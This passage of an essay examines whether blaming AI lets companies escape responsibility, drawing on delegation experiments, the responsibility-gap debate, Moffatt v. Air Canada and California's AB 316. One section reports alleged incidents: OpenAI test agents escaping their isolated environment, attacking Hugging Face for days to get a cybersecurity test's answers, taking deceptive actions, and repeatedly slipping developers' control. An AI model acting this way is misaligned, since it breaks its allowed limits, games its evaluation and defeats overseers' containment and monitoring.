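Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), came closer to measuring the motive. They used a dictator game, in which one person decides how to split money (here $10) with another who has no say. Participants could involve ChatGPT, which then made the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% chose to do it, and they gave significantly less money. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program followed the same steps, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having any intermediary.

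Two further results suggest that participants used ChatGPT partly to avoid guilt. Those who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were more likely to involve it. So were those with a generous disposition, who would normally give more and therefore had more guilt to avoid. But participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. Participants who had just kept most of the money also had a reason to say that the AI was responsible.

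Hüholt and Szech ran two experiments with 5,639 participants. Participants chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net, which would protect one child from malaria, and a $7 donation for vitamin A for seven children. They could also leave the choice to a delegate and never learn the result. In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% of those who could delegate to an AI did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to another participant. In the second, with more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

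The second experiment also varied whether the donation was real. If people delegate to escape a burden, they should delegate more when the choice has consequences. Delegation to AI fit this pattern, at 29.7% for real donations and 25.9% for hypothetical ones. Delegation to a human was lower for real donations (15.9%) than for hypothetical ones (20.7%). People who delegated to a person rated their responsibility about 0.8 points lower on a five-point scale than those who decided for themselves, and people who delegated to an AI rated it about 1 point lower. Hüholt and Szech accept that delegating may not be what lowered these ratings, because people who feel less responsible may be more willing to delegate.

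The reasons participants gave suggest otherwise. In the first experiment, 12 of those who delegated to a person (44%) and 13 of those who delegated to the AI (19%) said they wanted to hand over responsibility, out of 400 who had each option. So the AI attracted almost no extra delegators who gave that reason. It did attract more people who thought it would make a better decision, 30 compared with 1 for the human delegate, although nobody had told them anything about how it worked.

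Hüholt and Szech suspect that this confidence is partly an excuse. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its moral abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical, while those with a human delegate gave the same rating in both cases. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so making the decision real probably raised the ratings. But the difference is small, and it is hard to distinguish a sincerely believed excuse from an opinion.

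In the study closest to Chowdhury's own example, which used a fictional layoff, Freisinger and Schneider found in interviews that the main reason people gave for delegating to AI was to ease the burden of responsibility, according to Hüholt and Szech. But other people may still blame a manager who feels better after letting software pick the names. Hüholt and Szech also cite a 2024 study by Dong and Bocian, who found that people assign more responsibility to an AI for their own wrongdoing than for other people's. If so, "the AI did it" persuades the person who says it more than the audience. In Feier's study, 56% of participants delegated to the algorithm and 46% to another person, a difference that could be due to chance, so they didn't seem to expect much from the excuse either.

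### Does human-like wording move blame?

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold the portrait *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500. Obvious, a Paris art collective, had made it with AI software and apparently reused code by a young programmer, Robbie Barrat, who received none of the money. Obvious told reporters that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art". In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues tested whether such language affects whom people hold responsible.

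About 320 people recruited online read a story about art made with AI. One version described the AI as a tool that an artist used, and the other described it as an artist itself. Readers of the second version held the AI more responsible and the human artist less responsible. But they also held the technologist who created the learning algorithm more responsible, and gave the technologist a larger share of the prize money or of a fine for breach of copyright.

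So the description shifted responsibility away from the person using the AI and towards both the AI and the person who built it. That helps an insurer that buys claims software more than the firm that wrote it. If the result carries over to chatbots, a developer that makes its product sound human could get more of the blame, the opposite of what Chowdhury expects.

Epstein and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their design. The second story gave the AI human-like qualities but also had it act independently. Readers may have been responding to the AI's actions, which would be reasonable, rather than to the human-like language.

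In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared texts with the same content, written with or without human-like language about AI. Of their 815 American participants, 718 read seven or eight pages about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other replaced that phrase with "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants considered short cases of harm and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible.

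Across both technologies, the evidence favoured wording having no effect on any of the three rankings. For the texts about language models alone, it still favoured no effect on the developer or deployer's ranking but was inconclusive for the user and the AI. The remaining 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophe, and their view of AI's effect on society became much more negative. Hou and colleagues take this as proof that a single reading session can change minds. However, the same articles didn't change the rankings of users or developers, so rankings may be too crude to show a change, since a reader could blame a company much less than before and still put it first.

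The experiment also tests Chowdhury's complaint only indirectly. Participants read general articles about the technology, then judged harms that the researchers described the same way to everyone. Chowdhury objects to how the harm itself is described, as in "AI model erases company database". A more direct test would give people two reports of the same failure that differ only in the subject of the sentence, and ask them to rate each party's blame on a separate scale.

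There is better evidence that blame shifts when people believe an AI has something like a mind. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* presents correlational and experimental evidence, from scenarios based on real life, that people who see a mind in an AI blame it more and the company less. Of these experiments, this is the strongest support for Chowdhury because it directly concerns blame on the company. But Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between how human-like their jurors considered everyday AI systems and how much they blamed the AI in their case. Lima and colleagues tried to change how autonomous an AI seemed to participants and failed, so beliefs about machines may also be hard to change with a short text. Years of using chatbots that say "I'm sorry" might change them, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

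### Do companies choose their words to avoid blame?

None of these experiments tested Chowdhury's claim that companies intentionally use human-like language to push responsibility onto AI. The participants were students, online volunteers and members of the public, not executives or press officers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of such language, still describes companies evading blame by pointing to their AI "agent" as an extreme case that could happen.

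The two companies in this research don't fit her claim neatly. Lufthansa blamed a machine, but called it a booking system. Obvious did use human-like language, but it had a success to sell and gave the AI credit the company could have taken, which suggests a commercial motive. Comparing how the same company describes its successes and its failures would help show why it uses such language. If it writes "we" when it launches products but "the AI" when data is deleted, it is more likely to be avoiding blame. Even then, a press officer might have picked up the habit from newspapers.

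## Can the AI ever be the right thing to blame?

Chowdhury's comparison of AI with a crashed car can be made stronger. Blaming someone makes sense only if they could have understood why they shouldn't do what they did. We can blame a drunk driver but not his car, because only the driver could have understood why he shouldn't drive drunk. Blame also leads people to apologise, pay compensation and take more care. A chatbot can print an apology, but it has no money and won't improve unless somebody changes it. That leaves only the people who built the system or put it to use as candidates for blame.

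The last step doesn't follow, because there may be nobody to blame, as when lightning burns down a house. Chowdhury makes two claims, that the AI isn't responsible and that people are, and someone could accept one and reject the other.

### Could it be nobody's fault?

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this happens with machines that learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

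1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts by, in response to surroundings that its maker can't predict.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator therefore has enough control over some of the things it does.
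4. It would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for those things.

The result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm but no human meets the usual conditions for blame. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer might have been able to prove that waiting times would fall in the long run, but it could not have predicted what the lift would do that day. Such errors are unavoidable because the lift learns by trying things out.

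Matthias attributes the error to the machine but doesn't conclude that it deserves blame. He compares these cases to a technician who loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars, where nobody is at fault and society bears the loss. If he is right, blaming the AI is still a poor excuse, though people may have a good one when nobody could have foreseen the error.

The argument depends on what a person must foresee to be blamed. Matthias asks whether the maker could have predicted the particular error, but people blame someone for taking a risk even if he could only have predicted the kind of harm it might cause. A drunk driver couldn't have predicted which cyclist he would hit and may have had little control by the time he hit him, but he chose to drive knowing that drunk drivers hit people. Likewise, the manufacturer knew that the lift would sometimes strand someone.

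Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point". In another footnote he dismisses statistics about how well lifts perform, because they don't guarantee that any one lift will work. But a manufacturer needs statistics, not a guarantee, to decide whether a lift is safe enough to sell, and people can blame it for deciding to sell.

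How far this reply applies depends on what people knew. A post on Oxford's Uehiro blog applies the question to autonomous weapons. If officials deploy a weapon they know will commit war crimes, they are responsible and there is no gap. A gap is most plausible when they didn't know the weapon could do this, but even then, ignorance excuses them only if they made a reasonable effort to find out.

There are probably still cases in which a developer tested a system thoroughly and took sensible precautions, but it did a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect. *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, describes a "deficit" in which theories of responsibility can assign less of it than people strongly feel somebody should bear. That feeling may sometimes be mistaken. Each case also makes the next easier to foresee, so developers become less able to excuse the harm as unexpected.

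Since liability doesn't require fault, a company can pay for a harm without deserving blame for it. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat Matthias's gap as one of four, the one about who is culpable. The other three concern explanations owed to the people affected, explanations owed to the public, and the duty to prevent harm. A company that isn't to blame can still explain its actions and fix the problem.

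Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome when people face tragic choices, where something morally important is lost whatever they do. A doctor faces one when two patients both need the only ventilator. Danaher says people cope by telling themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, handing it to someone else, or making it and living with the consequences. Handing it to a colleague moves the burden onto the colleague. A machine has no conscience, so delegating to one may be less of a burden overall, but only if people accept that nobody is to blame for the result.

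This is a good defence of a narrow practice. The doctor would not have deserved blame whichever patient she chose, so the machine spares her undeserved guilt. The hospital still has to explain how the machine chooses and why there was only one ventilator. An insurer that refuses a valid claim to save money can't use the same defence, because it could have paid. Managers may also be tempted to call a decision tragic when it is only unpleasant to announce.

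### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents ran on experimental models, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet while it evaluated their hacking abilities. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports allegations that about 700 of them took part in an attack lasting roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

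Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to do this, so it is a harder case for Chowdhury than a layoff. "The agents did it" is true, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of agents could reach the internet and carry on for days. Her preferred wording, "the product failed", at least points to the company. But the models were not yet a product, and they had hacked fairly well. The failure was in OpenAI's containment and monitoring.

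California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI on 16 November, made the same argument as Chowdhury and blamed the company for its decisions. "OpenAI built dangerous models. OpenAI tested them without adequate monitoring and controls," he told reporters, according to Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. He rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines".

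In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI:

- knew that its models behaved unpredictably and often took destructive or deceptive actions to complete their tasks
- deliberately left out, during experiments, safeguards that it puts in the models it releases
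- ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment
- learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later.

Matthias treats unpredictability as a reason not to blame the maker, but Bonta treats it as a reason for blame if the maker knew about it. Bonta has the better argument if his facts are right. A company that can't tell what its system will do has more reason to contain it and watch it closely, and it can be to blame without having guessed that Hugging Face would be the target.

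These are still allegations, and it is easier to call an event "entirely foreseeable" after it has happened. Xinhua reported that Bonta's office also alleges OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. That total doesn't show what OpenAI could have foreseen in July. A court would also need to know how many of the incidents happened before then and what the staff learned from them.

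OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He did not blame the agents. If every major lab had noticed the problem before July, OpenAI had good reason to expect it, even if it was unfair of the state to single the company out.

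### Does calling an AI an agent excuse its maker?

Several critics think the problem starts when people describe AI as something that acts. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and obscures the real issues. The philosopher Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that AI is a tool and that humanising it helps its creators avoid responsibility. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, called the phrase "autonomous decision maker" a fiction that enables "blame laundering with better vocabulary", according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026).

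However, one party can act without excusing another. If a delivery driver runs a red light on his round and hits someone, he is at fault, and his employer will usually have to pay as well. SmarterArticles also describes a Harvard group's proposal to sort AI agents as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever controls the agent. Under the traditional common law, the keeper of a wild animal has to pay for the harm it does even if he was careful, while a dog's owner usually pays only if he knew the dog was dangerous. We have reason to expect more of a wolf's keeper because the wolf pursues goals of its own.

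Employers often don't have to pay for what an employee does purely for his own purposes, outside his job. A company could argue that the same should apply to its AI agents, and the phrase "rogue agents" suggests that they acted for their own purposes. But Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. If so, they were still working on the task OpenAI had given them, by means it hadn't approved. A human employee who did that could be held responsible himself, but an AI agent can't, so more of the responsibility falls on the company.

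Describing an AI system's goals can even help the people accusing its maker. Chowdhury told Info-Tech Research Group that the technology is "simply executing a command", which may have been badly specified. That describes a payroll program well, but it doesn't explain why agents taking a test would attack another company. "They were trying to get the answers" does explain it, and it helps engineers prevent another attack. Bonta's office uses similar language when it alleges that the models can be deceptive and adversarial in pursuit of their tasks. A developer that understands what its models tend to pursue will find it harder to claim that their behavior was a surprise.

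Chowdhury's thesis doesn't need AI to be a simple tool. Malik assumed in 2023 that AI was one, which was reasonable for software that only suggested a matching face to a detective. The assumption is less reasonable for agents that plan and work around obstacles. Chowdhury's statement that ["AI isn't doing anything"](Future Around & Find Out) is false of these agents in the ordinary sense of "doing".

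Chowdhury's thesis requires only that the AI not take the blame in people's place. It would hold even if a future AI understood moral reasons well enough to deserve blame, because more than one party can be guilty of the same act, as when two people rob a bank together. Chowdhury would then have to give up the comparison with a car, but she could still demand that the company answer for its decisions.

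Legal personhood for AI could shift responsibility more effectively than any headline. A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) notes that American states are drafting laws to prohibit it, and that some opponents fear it would spread responsibility away from humans. If an AI system could owe its own debts, as a company can, its maker might be able to leave the system with debts and no money to pay them.

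### Is AI welfare "theater"?

Chowdhury told Info-Tech Research Group that Anthropic was "particularly guilty" of describing AI in terms such as intent and manipulation. She found it "mind boggling" that the company had set up a team to look after the AI's welfare, and called all of this "theater". She argued that AI companies benefit when people believe their systems show signs of sentience and will, because that belief hides the pursuit of profit.

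Anthropic gives other reasons. When it announced its research on model welfare in April 2025, it said that AI models can now communicate, plan and pursue goals, and that scientists disagree about whether such systems could be conscious. It presented the research as a response to that uncertainty and didn't claim that its Claude models have feelings. In August 2025 it gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, as an easy precaution in case their welfare matters. Anthropic also defends using human terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom" in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, saying it expects Claude to reason with human concepts because Claude learned from human writing.

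These reasons are coherent, but they come from a company that benefits from looking conscientious and from selling a product that seems to be more than a program. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive matters. Even if Chowdhury is right about the motive, concern for an AI's welfare isn't in itself moral outsourcing, because something can deserve care without deserving blame. A baby, for example, can suffer but isn't responsible for anything. If Claude could suffer, Anthropic would have more responsibility as a result.

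Her worry is more plausible as a prediction about the public. People who see a mind in an AI tend to blame it more and the company less, so talk of AI welfare could protect Anthropic whether or not anyone there intends it to. Such talk would become moral outsourcing if Anthropic responded to a harm by discussing Claude's intentions and leaving out its own decisions about training and release.

### Can a company blame its AI in court?

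Air Canada came close to blaming its chatbot for a mistake. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

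In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". People often quote the "separate legal entity" wording as the airline's own, but it is Rivers's summary. The airline's argument would have been weak even if a human had given the advice, since companies are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

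Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. Rivers awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision supports Chowdhury, but it doesn't bind other courts, and it was an easy case because the airline already had a written policy that anyone could have checked the chatbot's answer against.

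California has addressed harder cases with AB 316, a law in force since 1 January 2026. When a plaintiff alleges that AI harmed them, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

Under AB 316, defendants can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was partly at fault. The law also doesn't make anyone automatically liable, so the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

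Developers can therefore still make a version of Matthias's argument. In a Californian court, a developer cannot argue that "the agent acted on its own", but it can argue that "no reasonable developer would have expected this", and it will probably cite the agent's unpredictable behaviour as evidence. Judges will have to separate the permitted argument from the forbidden one. The answer to the permitted argument is Bonta's point that a developer who knew its agents were unpredictable should have taken precautions.

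Under AB 316, defendants can still point to other people's fault. This matters because Nguyen's mock jurors, once told that an AI can't bear fault, often moved some of its share to the user or the victim. A software firm can encourage real jurors to do the same, and an insurer can point to its clerk. The law rules out blaming the machine, but jurors still have to work out who had the control and knowledge to prevent the harm.
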